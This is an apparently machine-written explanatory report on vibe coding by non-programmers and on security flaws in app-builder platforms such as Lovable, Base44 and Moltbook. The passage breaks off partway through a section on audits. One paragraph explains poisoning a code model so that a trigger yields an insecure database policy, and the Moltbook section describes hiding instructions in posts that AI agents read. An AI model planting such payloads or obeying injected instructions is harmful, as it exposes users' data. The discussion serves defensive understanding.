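# Vibe coding by non-programmers and the security of unreviewed applications

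## Who builds software without reading it, and where its security is decided

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI system and accepting the code with little or no inspection. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term in a February 2025 post, with his own small throwaway projects in mind. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, describes the method as prompting the AI, accepting whatever it produces, skipping the diffs (displays of which lines changed) and pasting error messages back in until they stop. Since Karpathy's post, hosted services called app builders, such as Lovable, Base44, Bolt and Replit, have brought this method to people who have never programmed. A user types what the application should do, and the service writes it, runs it and gives it a public web address.

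The term, Collins Dictionary's Word of the Year for 2025, has broadened in meaning. Osmani complains that people now apply it to anything from a weekend hack to a disciplined process in which engineers supervise AI agents. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a review of 142 studies on the subject, uses the broad sense, in which natural language is the main interface and the amount of human review varies. According to gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy proposed a separate name for the supervised kind, "agentic engineering", a year after his first post.

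The narrow sense of "vibe coding" is the useful one for security. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as checking software by watching what it does, without trying to understand the code line by line. People who work this way can reject an agent's code only for problems they see on the screen, whereas an engineer who reads the code can reject it for any reason.

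A non-programmer here is a person who cannot read the code they deploy well enough to judge it, unlike Karpathy, who could have read his code and chose not to. Ge and colleagues model vibe coding as a system of a human, a project and a coding agent. In their model, the human can turn needs into instructions and judge outputs, accepting or rejecting them with feedback. A shop owner can give the instructions, perhaps better than a hired developer who has never worked in a shop, but she can judge only the part of the output that she can see.

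*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey of 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-generated code but differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, while only non-developers reported never checking. These are self-reports from an online panel, and the group labels are somewhat unreliable. Of 96 people who classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, 25 chose a different group the second time. Only one switched between non-developer and professional, so the contrast between those two groups probably holds.

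### How many people, and how many applications

The best figures are self-reported by Lovable, a Swedish company. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, notes that nobody has audited them. In November 2025 its chief executive, Anton Osika, told a conference in Lisbon that the company was approaching 8 million users, up from 2.3 million active users that July. He said users were building 100,000 new products a day (Çıtak, 2025, *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*).

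The rate has since risen, to about a million new projects a week in June 2026. By November 2026 it was 1.2 million, or roughly 170,000 a day, according to *How did Lovable grow so fast?* by Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at the company. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports that the total since the launch in November 2024 had passed 60 million by August. The figure of 8 million users is now a year old and almost certainly too low.

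Not every project becomes an application that people use. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) gathered 8,695 vibe-coded web applications from public code repositories and found 984 of them (11.32%) running at a public address. If that share held for everything people make on Lovable, some 136,000 new applications would go public each week. This estimate could be well off in either direction, because the sample consists of fairly large, documented projects built with either Lovable or Anthropic's Claude Code, but it suggests that there are millions of public applications. Verna reports more than a billion visits a month to applications built on Lovable alone.

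Other app builders publish less. Base44, which the website company Wix bought in 2025, had 2 million users that November, according to CTech's *Base44 becomes Wix’s surprise growth engine with 2 million users, $50M ARR*. Replit had over 50 million in March 2026, according to Data Phoenix's *Replit launches Agent 4*. But Replit dates from 2016, years before an AI system could build an application, so its total must include people who came to write code by hand. Adding the companies' totals would also count some people twice.

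*A first look at the build economy* (Lovable, 2026), which draws on usage data and a May 2026 user survey, reports that 80% of people building on Lovable place themselves in non-technical roles and nearly two-thirds come from outside the technology industry. However, job role is a poor measure of whether someone can read code. A founder may have programmed for years, while a network technician may never have looked at a web application's code. The 80% figure makes it likely that non-programmers are the majority on the platform, but it is not a reliable estimate of their share.

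Nearly eight in ten of the users Lovable surveyed hoped to earn money from what they were building, and Lovable says more than a third of those users were already earning some. An application that earns money usually has customers, so it usually holds other people's data.

### What is left for a person to approve

With the first AI coding tools, a person decided whether each suggestion went into the program. From about 2018, Tabnine, and later GitHub Copilot, completed lines and whole functions inside an editor. From late 2022, ChatGPT wrote code on request, which the user then copied into the program. Editors such as Cursor later proposed changes to many files at once. Coding agents such as Devin and Claude Code now write and edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until a task is done. Jha and colleagues sort these ways of working into six levels of autonomy, based on what the agent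 may do without permission and what a human must still approve.

| Level | What the agent does | What the human still approves |
|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion |
| L1, guided generation | Writes fragments in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy each fragment into the project |
| L2, multi-file editing | Proposes edits across the project | Each set of changes, shown as a diff |
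| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages | Individual commands or risky steps, while supervising |
| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, builds, tests and submits the work | The finished outcome, such as a deployed application |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvements on its own | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions |

At L4, humans only look at the finished product before approving it. For a non-programmer, that product is a working page, while for a professional it may still be something she can review, such as a pull request (a set of proposed changes that a colleague reads before it joins the main code).

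Jha and colleagues stress that the levels describe how someone uses an agent, so one product can operate at L2 for one person and at L4 for another. Although they don't take the point this far, non-programmers effectively work at L4 whatever controls the product offers. Approval at L2 assumes that the user can read a diff. Non-programmers can approve one without understanding it, but their approval provides no information about the code.

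App builders are trying to make their products more autonomous. In November, Replit (2026) launched Missions, in which the user sets an outcome, a budget and boundaries, and a swarm of agents plans, builds and tests. In Replit's own example, the agents took two days to build a platform for monitoring the company's applications, within a budget of $3,000. Lovable wants its product to help carry out work without waiting for a prompt, which comes close to L5.

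### One request, from prompt to public address

Suppose a physiotherapist with a small clinic types a request into an app builder for a site where patients can book an appointment and leave their name, phone number and reason for the visit. She has made a security decision by choosing to collect health information over the internet, but she has left another open because she didn't say who may read it.

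A vibe-coding platform adds to a user's request before sending it to a model. In this step, which Jha and colleagues call context management, the platform gathers instructions, the earlier conversation and relevant project files into a single block of text for the model. If that text includes advice on security, the platform's staff probably put it there.

The platforms usually choose the model too. In August 2026, Replit made GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, the default for subscribers on its Core and Pro plans. Its agent automatically switches to another model when a task seems to need one (Forlini, 2026, *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*). Lovable also divides the work among several models. The physiotherapist does not need to know which company's model wrote her booking form.

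Then the model plans and writes the application, and most of the security decisions are made at this stage. The plan determines whether patients have to log in, which tables the database contains, which outside packages the site depends on, and where, if anywhere, the application checks who may read a booking. Deng and colleagues see this as the main difference from earlier AI assistance, in which developers designed the system and the AI filled in pieces of it. In vibe coding, the AI also produces the design, often without much human review.

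The agent next sets up what the code needs to run. Lovable lets users host applications as well as build them, even on its free tier, according to Sacra. Replit also generates the code and provides the cloud infrastructure it runs on, as SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026) describes. The platform's default settings therefore determine whether data is open or closed when the generated code sets no access rule.

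After that, the agent runs the site, feeds any error messages back to the model and tries again. This loop is good at removing faults that stop the program. But a missing access rule doesn't stop the program or produce an error message, so the loop ends without adding the rule unless somebody has written a test for it.

Finally, the physiotherapist looks at the preview. She books a test appointment, sees it appear in the calendar and presses publish, which is the only approval she gives. The platform may run a security scan around this point. Lovable, for example, lists automatic and scheduled scanning among the features it has added since December 2025. The platform also decides whether a warning from the scan blocks publication or only appears on a page she may not open.

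### One database rule

Some of the finished site's code runs in the visitor's browser, where it draws the calendar and the form. Any visitor can read and alter this code because it runs on their own machine. Other code may run on a server, a computer that the platform controls, and visitors never receive that code. The bookings are stored in a database. A program that contacts the database includes a key in its request. The key is a string of characters that identifies the kind of caller.

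A public key belongs in browser code. Everyone who opens the site receives a copy, so the key protects nothing by itself, and the safety of the data depends on the rules that the database applies to callers who present it. A secret key belongs on the server only, since on a hosted database service such as Supabase it bypasses those rules. An agent that puts the secret key into browser code has handed full access to every visitor. (These keys are more like passwords than like the paired keys of public-key cryptography, despite the similar name.)

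Many sites of this kind do without a server for everyday reading and writing. The browser code contacts the database directly, with the public key. Access control, meaning the enforced rules on who may read or change which data, then rests entirely on the database, and the usual tool for it is row-level security (RLS), a set of rules that decide row by row what each user may read or write. For the clinic, a simple rule in Supabase's dialect looks like this:

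```sql
alter table bookings enable row level security;

create policy "patients read their own bookings"
on bookings for select
using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

The first statement turns on row-level security for the bookings table. The policy allows a user to read a row only if the user ID stored in it matches the ID of the logged-in user, which `auth.uid()` returns.

Suppose the table holds 400 bookings, one of them made by a patient named Ana. When Ana logs in and her page requests bookings, the database checks each row against the condition and returns only the one that contains her identifier. Someone who has not logged in has no identifier, so no row meets the condition and the database returns an empty list. A real site needs more rules, so that patients can add bookings and staff can see the whole calendar, but those rules take the same form.

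Without the rule, the stranger can open the site, find the database's address and public key with the developer tools that come with any browser, and request the table. The database returns all 400 rows, with the names, phone numbers and reasons for each visit. He doesn't have to guess a password or break into anything. If nothing restricts writing either, he can also change or delete the appointments.

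The application looks the same to its maker whether or not the database restricts each patient to their own bookings. Ana's page requests only the bookings whose patient is Ana, so it displays one row either way. A physiotherapist who tests her site by logging in as a patient will see one booking even if the site is unsafe. To notice the difference, she would have to send a request that her own page never sends, and she would think of doing that only if she already understood the problem.

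A rule that is too strict, unlike one that is too loose, causes a problem the maker can see. The staff calendar comes up empty, the physiotherapist complains to the agent, and the agent changes the rule. One easy fix is a policy whose condition is just `true`, which fills the calendar but gives every caller every row, even though row-level security is still nominally on. A maker who can judge only by the screen will therefore tend to loosen the rules over time, because she notices only the ones that are too strict.

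A server does not remove the problem. If its code returns booking number 57 to anyone who requests it, without checking who they are, the data is just as exposed, and the site again looks fine from Ana's account.

### Severity, kind and cause

Security researchers grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score rises if attackers can reach the flaw over the internet, if they need neither an account nor a victim's cooperation, and if they can use it to expose, alter or disable a lot. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated High, and scores of 9.0 or more are rated Critical. A missing row-level rule can score near the top because attackers can exploit it without logging in. Such gaps in sites generated by Lovable have a base score of 9.3 in the official vulnerability record that Deng and colleagues cite. The base score does not measure how likely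 an attack is or how many people's records are at risk.

Most audits classify flaws using categories from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes a Top Ten list of risks to web applications. The clinic's missing rule is an example of broken access control. Injection covers cases in which a program runs a visitor's input as a command, and authentication failures cover weak or absent checks on who is logging in. Deng and colleagues audited 200 deployed applications, found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them, and saw the risk concentrated in these categories.

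Neither scheme records why the flaw is there. An accidental flaw is a vulnerability that the model introduces without an attacker causing it. In poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants material in a model's training data, for instance in public code that AI companies collect, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The planted behaviour may have a trigger, which is the feature of a request or its context that sets it off. The payload is the insecure code that the model then produces. For the clinic, the trigger might be the mention of patients in a request for a booking site, and the payload might be a policy with the condition `true`. The same model could write sound rules for other requests, and tests without the trigger would not reveal the attack. Prompt injection is a different attack that leaves the model unchanged. The attacker hides instructions in something the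 agent reads while it works, such as a web page or a project file.

A poisoned payload can be identical to an accidental flaw. An auditor who found `using (true)` in the clinic's database could fix it in a minute, but couldn't tell from that line whether someone had planted it.

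## Reported failures in applications and app-builder platforms, 2025 to 2026

### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer looked at the network traffic of Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. Palmer worked in developer relations at Replit, which competes with Lovable. He altered one of the page's database requests to request the whole table of users, and the database returned the email addresses of about 500 people. As Palmer recounts in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, he reported this on X. Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts and the site. Linkable later came back with a $2 fee.

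The fault was that the table had no row-level rules. Palmer had first blamed the database key in the page's code, but that was only the public key.

He and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked Lovable Launched, a showcase of projects made on the platform. They got the list of projects by altering a request to the showcase, whose own database also lacked the rules. Their script opened each project's home page, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, and sent each one again, changed to request every record. Of 1,645 projects, 170 (10.3%) had at least one badly protected endpoint, meaning an address at which a database or server answers requests. The projects had 303 such endpoints in total. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services such as Google's Gemini. A stranger could have used the keys at the maker's expense.

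The script never logged in or went past the home page, so it must have missed some open tables. But some tables are meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't say how many of the 303 endpoints held private data. Showcased projects are also probably more polished than average and more likely to have real users, so the 10.3% rate from one showcase in March 2025 is a poor guide to Lovable's applications in general.

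Palmer and Low, both of Replit, emailed Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt three days later and sent nothing further. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that on 14 April an engineer at Palantir posted that he had "hacked" several sites from Lovable's recommendation page in 47 minutes and obtained home addresses, personal debts and API keys. The same day, Palmer and Low sent Lovable a formal notice and gave it 45 days before they would publish. Palmer had a commercial reason to find Lovable insecure, so the finding is more credible because someone outside Replit independently found the same vulnerability.

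On 24 April Lovable released a security scan that checked whether a table had any row-level rule, but not whether the rule was right. Palmer went back to Linkable a month later and found that the database now applied rules to logged-in users. When he deleted the part of his request that identified him as logged in, the database again returned all the data. He could also write to it, and he got past the site's payment system by adding a record for himself marked "paid". Anyone who had tested the site by logging in would have thought it was fixed. A Lovable employee maintained the site, so the failure can't be blamed entirely on customers' lack of knowledge.

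Palmer published on 29 May, and the flaw received the number CVE-2025-48757 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known security flaws. The entry, as reproduced in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a base score of 9.3 and describes attackers reading or writing arbitrary tables without logging in.

The CVE catalogue is designed for products that a vendor can fix by releasing a new version. Palmer's technical advisory, *CVE-2025-48757*, lists every version of Lovable as affected and none as fixed. A new version alone would not have corrected the rules already in customers' databases.

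According to the advisory, an owner should first open the database dashboard and check whether row-level security is on for each table, which a patient non-programmer could do. She should then read each policy for overly broad conditions, review the privileges granted to anonymous and logged-in users, and send requests for data that she should not receive. Most non-programmers would not know how to do these later checks. Row-level rules also apply to whole rows, so if a row holds both a public username and private payment details, a rule that opens the row for the username also exposes the payment details. The owner then has to change the design to store them in separate tables.

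### Whether the platform or the customer is responsible

Lovable disputes the CVE entry on the grounds that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". INCIBE's copy of the entry, last modified in April 2026, still includes this objection.

Lovable's position has considerable merit, because only the customer knows who is supposed to see what. A restaurant's menu and a clinic's bookings are both database tables, but only the menu should be public, and a platform that closed every table would break the menu. The databases also ran on Supabase, a separate service that customers connected to their projects. Albergotti observes that online services have been liable for their own security since the early web, while the makers of the tools used to build them have not. Lovable had told users in April that Supabase could expose data if they configured it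 badly, and had suggested a human security review for anything sensitive. On this view, a customer who collected people's debts without such a review took a risk that Lovable had warned her about.

The case against Lovable starts from the fact that the customer didn't write or see the missing rule and could not have judged it. Amjad Masad, chief executive of Lovable's rival Replit, told Albergotti that novices can't be expected to audit low-level settings, and that a tool that makes publishing easy should also guard against accidental exposure.

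Lovable also chose a design in which the browser connects directly to the database. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said of this design that "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low." He prefers applications that use a server to determine what a user may see and then fetch only that data.

Lovable also gave customers who believed its assurances little reason to pay for the human review it suggested. In the same thread, it told users that a site built with Lovable was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and that it would help them even if they knew nothing about security.

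The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of knowledge. The physiotherapist knows that her bookings are private, and it is fair to ask her to say so. But the platform can test whether the database rules keep them private, and she can't. Lovable's objection is therefore reasonable when a customer asked for a public list of patients, but much weaker when the customer asked for a booking site and got a database table that was open to the public.

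Albergotti thinks Lovable's real mistake was to promise security while leaving customers to provide it, and that a plain disclaimer would have been reasonable. A disclaimer would certainly have been more honest, but one addressed to the physiotherapist would not protect the patients in the table, who have no agreement with Lovable.

CVE-2025-48757 is hard to classify because each fault was in one customer's database, but the faults recurred across databases because of how the platform set them up. Sorting the reported failures by where the fault lies also shows who can fix them.

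| Kind of failure | Where the fault lies | Who can repair it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one application | Its own code or database rules | Its maker, with an agent or outside help | Moltbook, the education application |
| Flaw in a platform | Code that all its applications share | Only the platform | Base44, Adalo, Lovable's reopened chats |
| Unsafe default | A setting that leaves things open until someone closes them | The platform, or a maker who knows about the setting | Lovable's missing database rules, its public projects |

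### Flaws in one application

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch, became briefly famous at the end of January 2026. Its founder said on X that he had not written any of its code. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a Supabase key in the page's code. Once again, it was the public key and the database had no row-level rules.

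Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that its researchers could read about 4.75 million records, including some 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and the access tokens of 1.5 million agents. Any of these tokens would have let a stranger post as that agent. In some of the conversations, agents had shared keys to outside services such as OpenAI, so the damage could have spread to accounts outside Moltbook. The database also showed that the agents had about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the "revolutionary AI social network was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

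Strangers could also edit posts, which Nagli confirmed by changing the title of one. This was more serious than it would be on most sites because Moltbook's readers were AI agents, many of them able to act on their owners' behalf. An attacker could have hidden instructions in a popular post and reached thousands of agents at once. Wiz could not vouch for any of the posts or votes from the period when the database was open.

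Moltbook's team fixed the problem in under three hours, but it took four rounds of repairs. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair was in place at 01:00 the next day. The team first closed the tables of agents and owners, then those holding messages and votes. The researchers found that they could still change posts, and the team blocked that. The fourth repair closed three more open tables that the researchers had found, one of which held 29,631 email addresses of people waiting for a new product.

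Wiz traces the incident to a single configuration setting, but the repair was harder than that suggests. The team had specialists testing the database after each attempt. Someone working alone with a coding agent would probably have stopped after the first attempt, when the agent reported success and the site still worked.

Moltbook is less clearly a case about non-programmers. The founder said he supplied the "technical architecture" and AI did the rest, but someone who works that way may still be able to read code. The case does show that no code review stopped the flaw before launch. The flaw was not hard to find, since a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered the same misconfiguration independently.

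In February 2026, Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education application that Lovable hosted and featured on its Discover page, where it had drawn more than 100,000 views. The application's access check was backwards, so it blocked users who had logged in and admitted everyone who had not. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, this exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts from universities such as Berkeley and Davis, and some of the users were probably minors.

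Besides reading data, a stranger could delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk emails and access grade submissions without logging in, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*. Despite the headline, Khan found no malware.

An engineer reading the code would have had a good chance of spotting a condition that refuses logged-in users. The press reports do not explain why the application stayed up and in the showcase, even though the maker might also have been expected to notice the error, since locking out legitimate users usually shows on the screen. Perhaps the application's normal pages reached the data by another route, so that only an outsider probing the faulty functions would have met the backwards check.

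Khan wrote to Lovable's support desk, which closed his ticket without a reply. After the story came out, a spokesperson said that every Lovable project gets a free security scan before publication and that acting on its advice is up to the user. The company took the same position in 2025. That position would be more convincing if Lovable had said whether the scan detected this flaw, because a scan that only looked for the presence of an access check would have missed it.

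### Flaws in a platform

In July 2025, Wiz found a flaw in Base44 that people building applications on the platform could not have prevented, whatever their expertise. Base44 runs its customers' applications on shared infrastructure and supplies the login system for all of them. Companies used it for internal chatbots, knowledge bases and personnel work, and could restrict an application to invited staff who signed in through the company's own single sign-on.

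Researchers at Wiz gained access to a Base44 application whose owner had turned public registration off. They found that Base44 had left interactive documentation of its internal interfaces open to the public. The documentation listed two functions, one for registering a user and one for confirming the new account with an emailed code. Both functions required the application's identifier but not a login. Base44 put the identifier in the web address and files of every application, so the researchers could copy it, register with their own email address and enter the code they received.

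Affected customers had already chosen the strictest setting available. Reviewing their generated code would not have revealed the flaw, because the weak functions belonged to the platform. At most, they could have noticed an unfamiliar name among their users, which Wiz later advised customers to look for.

Wiz reported the flaw on 9 July and confirmed the next day that a single repair had removed it for every customer. Wix, Base44's owner, said it had found no evidence of abuse, which is only partly reassuring because an intruder's account would have looked much like any other new account. Unlike the problem with Lovable's database rules, a flaw in shared code puts every application at risk at once, but the platform can repair it overnight without customers needing to understand the problem.

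CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, describes a flaw (CVE-2026-10708) in Adalo, an app builder on which people assemble applications from ready-made components. It reports that one request to a component as simple as a leaderboard can return user records with email addresses and custom fields. Login tokens last twenty days, and nobody can revoke them. An attacker needs no application-specific secret, so he can harvest data from any application on Adalo. The company acknowledged the flaw but had no patch when CERT/CC published its notice. A maker who read the notice could do little except take sensitive data off the platform. Adalo began as a drag-and-drop builder, and CERT/CC does not attribute the flaw to AI-written code. People who built on platforms they could not inspect ran this kind of risk before vibe coding.

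### Unsafe defaults, and Lovable's public projects

The Lovable dispute of April 2026 involved both a platform flaw and a bad default, and much of the argument came from confusing the two. On 20 April, the X user weezerOSINT said that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other people's projects, including the source code, any database credentials in it, and the maker's whole conversation with the agent. The Next Web reported that five requests were enough to do this. One of the projects, which belonged to the Danish non-profit Connected Women in AI, gave access to real people's names, job titles and payment-system identifiers. Sifted reports that the researcher also read a project's full chat history and found names, emails and dates of birth in it.

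Lovable replied that it had not suffered a data breach, that the code of public projects was visible by design, and that its documentation had been unclear. Later the same day it apologised for that answer and explained that it had modelled its projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, so "public" meant that anyone could see the code and the chat. Many users had thought it meant only that people could visit the finished application. Until May 2025, users on the free plan could not make a project private. In December 2025 the company made new projects private by default and shut off access to the chats of public ones. In February 2026, while reorganising its permissions, it accidentally made those chats visible again.

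The reopened chats were therefore a flaw in the platform, and Lovable accepted the blame for them. Outsiders had reported the problem through HackerOne, which receives vulnerability reports for its clients. HackerOne's reviewers closed the reports because they thought the chats were meant to be visible. The earliest report came on 3 March, 48 days before the story broke. In a post that week, Osika said that his team had learned of the problem from X because Lovable's own disclosure process "was broken", and that HackerOne was not at fault. Lovable fixed the problem within hours of learning about it.

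The exposure of source code is harder to judge. The Stack quotes the researcher's test, in which Lovable refused a request for a project created in April 2026 but returned all the code for an older project by the same developer, edited ten days earlier, in response to the same request. The researcher concluded that Lovable had patched new projects and left the old ones unpatched. But Lovable's account would also explain the result if the new project was private by default and the old one was still public.

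The distinction hardly matters for a free user who built something in early 2025. She had no private option then, and a later change of default did not affect her existing project. She could have noticed more than the owner of an unprotected table, since the word "Public" was on her screen, but she couldn't see how much Lovable meant by it.

The reports also mention database credentials in the code but don't specify whether these were public or secret keys. If they were public keys, every visitor to the published sites already had them, and the personal data was exposed for the same reason as in CVE-2025-48757.

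Base44's labels for its access settings were also unclear in July 2025. The default setting required a login but let anyone sign up for one. Wiz noted that one of the two settings Base44 called private also let strangers register. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that researchers had found some vibe-coding tools made applications public unless users changed the setting.

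Palmer points out that Supabase turned on row-level security automatically for tables created in the dashboard's table editor, but not for tables created with written database commands. Coding agents generally write commands, so the default protected people who built their tables by hand, and had at least looked at them, but not people who left the work to an agent.

Researchers were still finding open databases in late 2026. On 3 November the German newspaper Handelsblatt published an analysis it had carried out with Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm (summarised in Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*). The firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive covering December 2025 to September 2026, of which 34,545 kept their data in Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in. Many of these entries must be harmless, since a shop has to show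 its products to every visitor. But 7,403 projects, about one in five of those that used Supabase, sent entries containing email addresses. Some of those will be contact addresses the owner meant to publish, but that does not explain the forum that exposed more than 80,000 profiles, or the 200,000 chat messages the researchers could read.

These pages were online well after Lovable introduced its scan, though some of the projects may have been older than the scan. Making projects private by default would not have helped, because that setting governs the code and the chat, not the published application's database, which needs its own rules.

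### How common such failures are

Some reported cases should not be counted as vibe-coding failures. In July 2025, Tea, an app where women warn each other about men they have dated, leaked tens of thousands of users' images, and many people online blamed vibe coding. The company said the files came from an old storage system with data from people who had joined before February 2024, a year before Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding". No good evidence has connected the leak to AI-written code.

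The genuine cases can't be added up into a failure rate either, because researchers choose where to look and rarely publicize applications that turn out to be fine. They have good reasons to look at Lovable: it is large, it displays its users' projects in a public gallery, and many of those projects use the same database service, so one script can test them all. The number of Lovable cases therefore isn't evidence that its applications are worse than those made with Bolt or Replit. Most of the people who looked also had something to gain. Wiz sells security products, and Palmer's employer sells a competing app builder. This doesn't make their findings false, and Lovable, Wix and Moltbook all fixed problems that outsiders had reported.

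The maker did not discover the exposure in any of these cases. That fits the argument that non-programmers have no means of noticing, although a maker who found an open table and quietly closed it would not have made the news. Makers do sometimes notice an attack that breaks something. Albergotti quotes one who posted in March 2025, "Guys, I'm under attack", and added that the problem was taking longer than usual to work out because they were not technical. Someone who only copies a table of customers breaks nothing that would alert the maker, so the shortage of proven thefts in these reports is weak evidence of how many there have been.

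There is also no comparison with software that people wrote by hand. Professionals leave databases open too. Wiz likens Moltbook to an earlier leak that it found at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab with many engineers, and Albergotti notes that even experienced developers get Supabase's access rules wrong. The faults in Base44's login system and Lovable's permissions were in the companies' own products. A small clinic that now gets its site from an agent may once have hired a cheap freelancer and got a site that was just as insecure, or it may have had no site and no patient data online. Comparing the security of the two kinds of application would require testing samples of both in the same way.

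## Scans and audits of deployed applications

To find out how common flaws are, researchers have to choose applications without knowing whether they have any, then test them all the same way. They can scan published sites from outside or audit source code.

In a scan, a program sends requests to a site as any visitor could. One script can cover thousands of sites, but it reaches only what is open to someone without an account. On the physiotherapist's site, a scan would find a bookings table that was open to everyone. It would miss a server that returned booking 57 to any logged-in patient, because the scanner has no patient account. A scan also can't establish whether the owner meant a table to be public, so a person has to decide from the contents.

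An auditor who has the code can trace a request from the booking form to the database, including the parts behind a login. But most makers never publish their code, and the code may not match the live site. If the physiotherapist had changed a database rule in her dashboard, the project's repository (its stored files and their history) might still contain the old one.

### Scans from outside

Red Access, an Israeli security firm, ran the largest scan while looking for "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their company's permission. In May 2026 it told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify (a web host), about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Axios opened several of the applications. One showed the internal finances of a Brazilian bank, another listed active clinical trials across the UK,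 and a third contained a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. Red Access also reported a hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients.

These makers had usually left the whole application open, a simpler fault than a missing database rule. According to Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, which quotes WIRED's report on the same research, many applications admitted anyone who had the web address, and others anyone who signed in with any email address. Some of the tools made applications public by default, and search engines had indexed many of them. A non-programmer could have noticed this kind of exposure by opening her site in a browser where she wasn't logged in, if she had thought to try. Dor Zvi, the chief executive of Red Access, doubts that she would, and said his own mother builds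 things with Lovable and wouldn't think about which roles should have access.

It isn't clear how many applications exposed sensitive data. WIRED describes the 5,000 as applications with almost no security and reports that about 40% of them exposed sensitive data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* puts the number that did so at close to 2,000. The sensitive cases are 1.3% of the 380,000 assets if all 5,000 applications are counted, or 0.5% if only the 2,000 are. Neither percentage is a failure rate for vibe-coded applications, because many of the assets may hold no private data and Netlify also hosts sites that programmers wrote by hand.

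The platforms objected that Red Access had not given them what they needed to check its findings. Lovable and Base44 said Red Access had sent them no web addresses, and Replit said it had been given only 24 hours before Red Access went to the press. Base44 added that the owners of two applications had made them public on purpose. These are fair objections to Red Access's total, but they don't affect the applications that Axios opened. Some of those went offline within days, after the companies heard about them, which suggests that their owners had not meant them to be public.

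Escape, a company that sells security scanners, looked for more technical faults. According to Escape's *Methodology*, its researchers collected about 5,600 applications from Lovable's showcase, Reddit and Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. More than 4,000 were Lovable applications, and only 159 came from Base44. The scanner searched each site's browser code for keys and for the addresses of databases and servers, then sent requests to those addresses to see what they would return. If a login check seemed to be missing, the scanner repeated the request without a login token.

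Escape reports more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. It considers these counts a minimum, because it avoided any test that might disrupt a site and excluded sites it could identify as belonging to schools or health services. But its staff checked only a sample of the findings by hand. Escape also counts flaws rather than affected applications, and one application can have several flaws, so its results don't give the share of applications that had a problem.

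Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports the share of apps with flaws, which varies greatly depending on what the company counts as a flaw. All the sites it scanned used Supabase.

| What counts | Sites | Share of 1,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Any flaw | 1,046 | 98% |
| A flaw rated Critical or High | 313 | 29% |
| A flaw rated Critical | 173 | 16% |
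| A table that anyone can read | 39 | 4% |

The 98% is mostly a count of missing security headers, which are instructions a site sends to the visitor's browser, for example to limit which scripts may run. They are a useful second line of defence, but a site without them does not necessarily leak anything. The 29% is little better as a measure of leaks, because Symbiotic Security rates the presence of Supabase's public key in the page's code as a High flaw and found it on 308 sites, although the key is meant to be there.

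The 16% depends on 172 sites that, according to the company, let strangers delete records. The company says it changed no data, so it must have inferred this from how the databases responded. A Supabase database can return a success message for a delete request even when its rules protect every row, so some of the 172 may be false alarms.

The 39 sites with readable tables are the most solid finding, but the 4% rate is probably too low. The scanner needed a site's public key to test its tables, and it found the key on only 308 sites. If it could test only those sites, about 13% of them had readable tables, close to the 10% in Palmer's scan of Lovable's showcase.

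### An audit of 200 applications

Deng and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit. They searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave, such as a settings folder called `.claude`, and found 74,800 repositories. They removed projects that were very small, very large or barely documented, along with tutorials and examples. Of the rest, they kept the 9,041 that an AI had started and in which AI had done at least 90% of the work.

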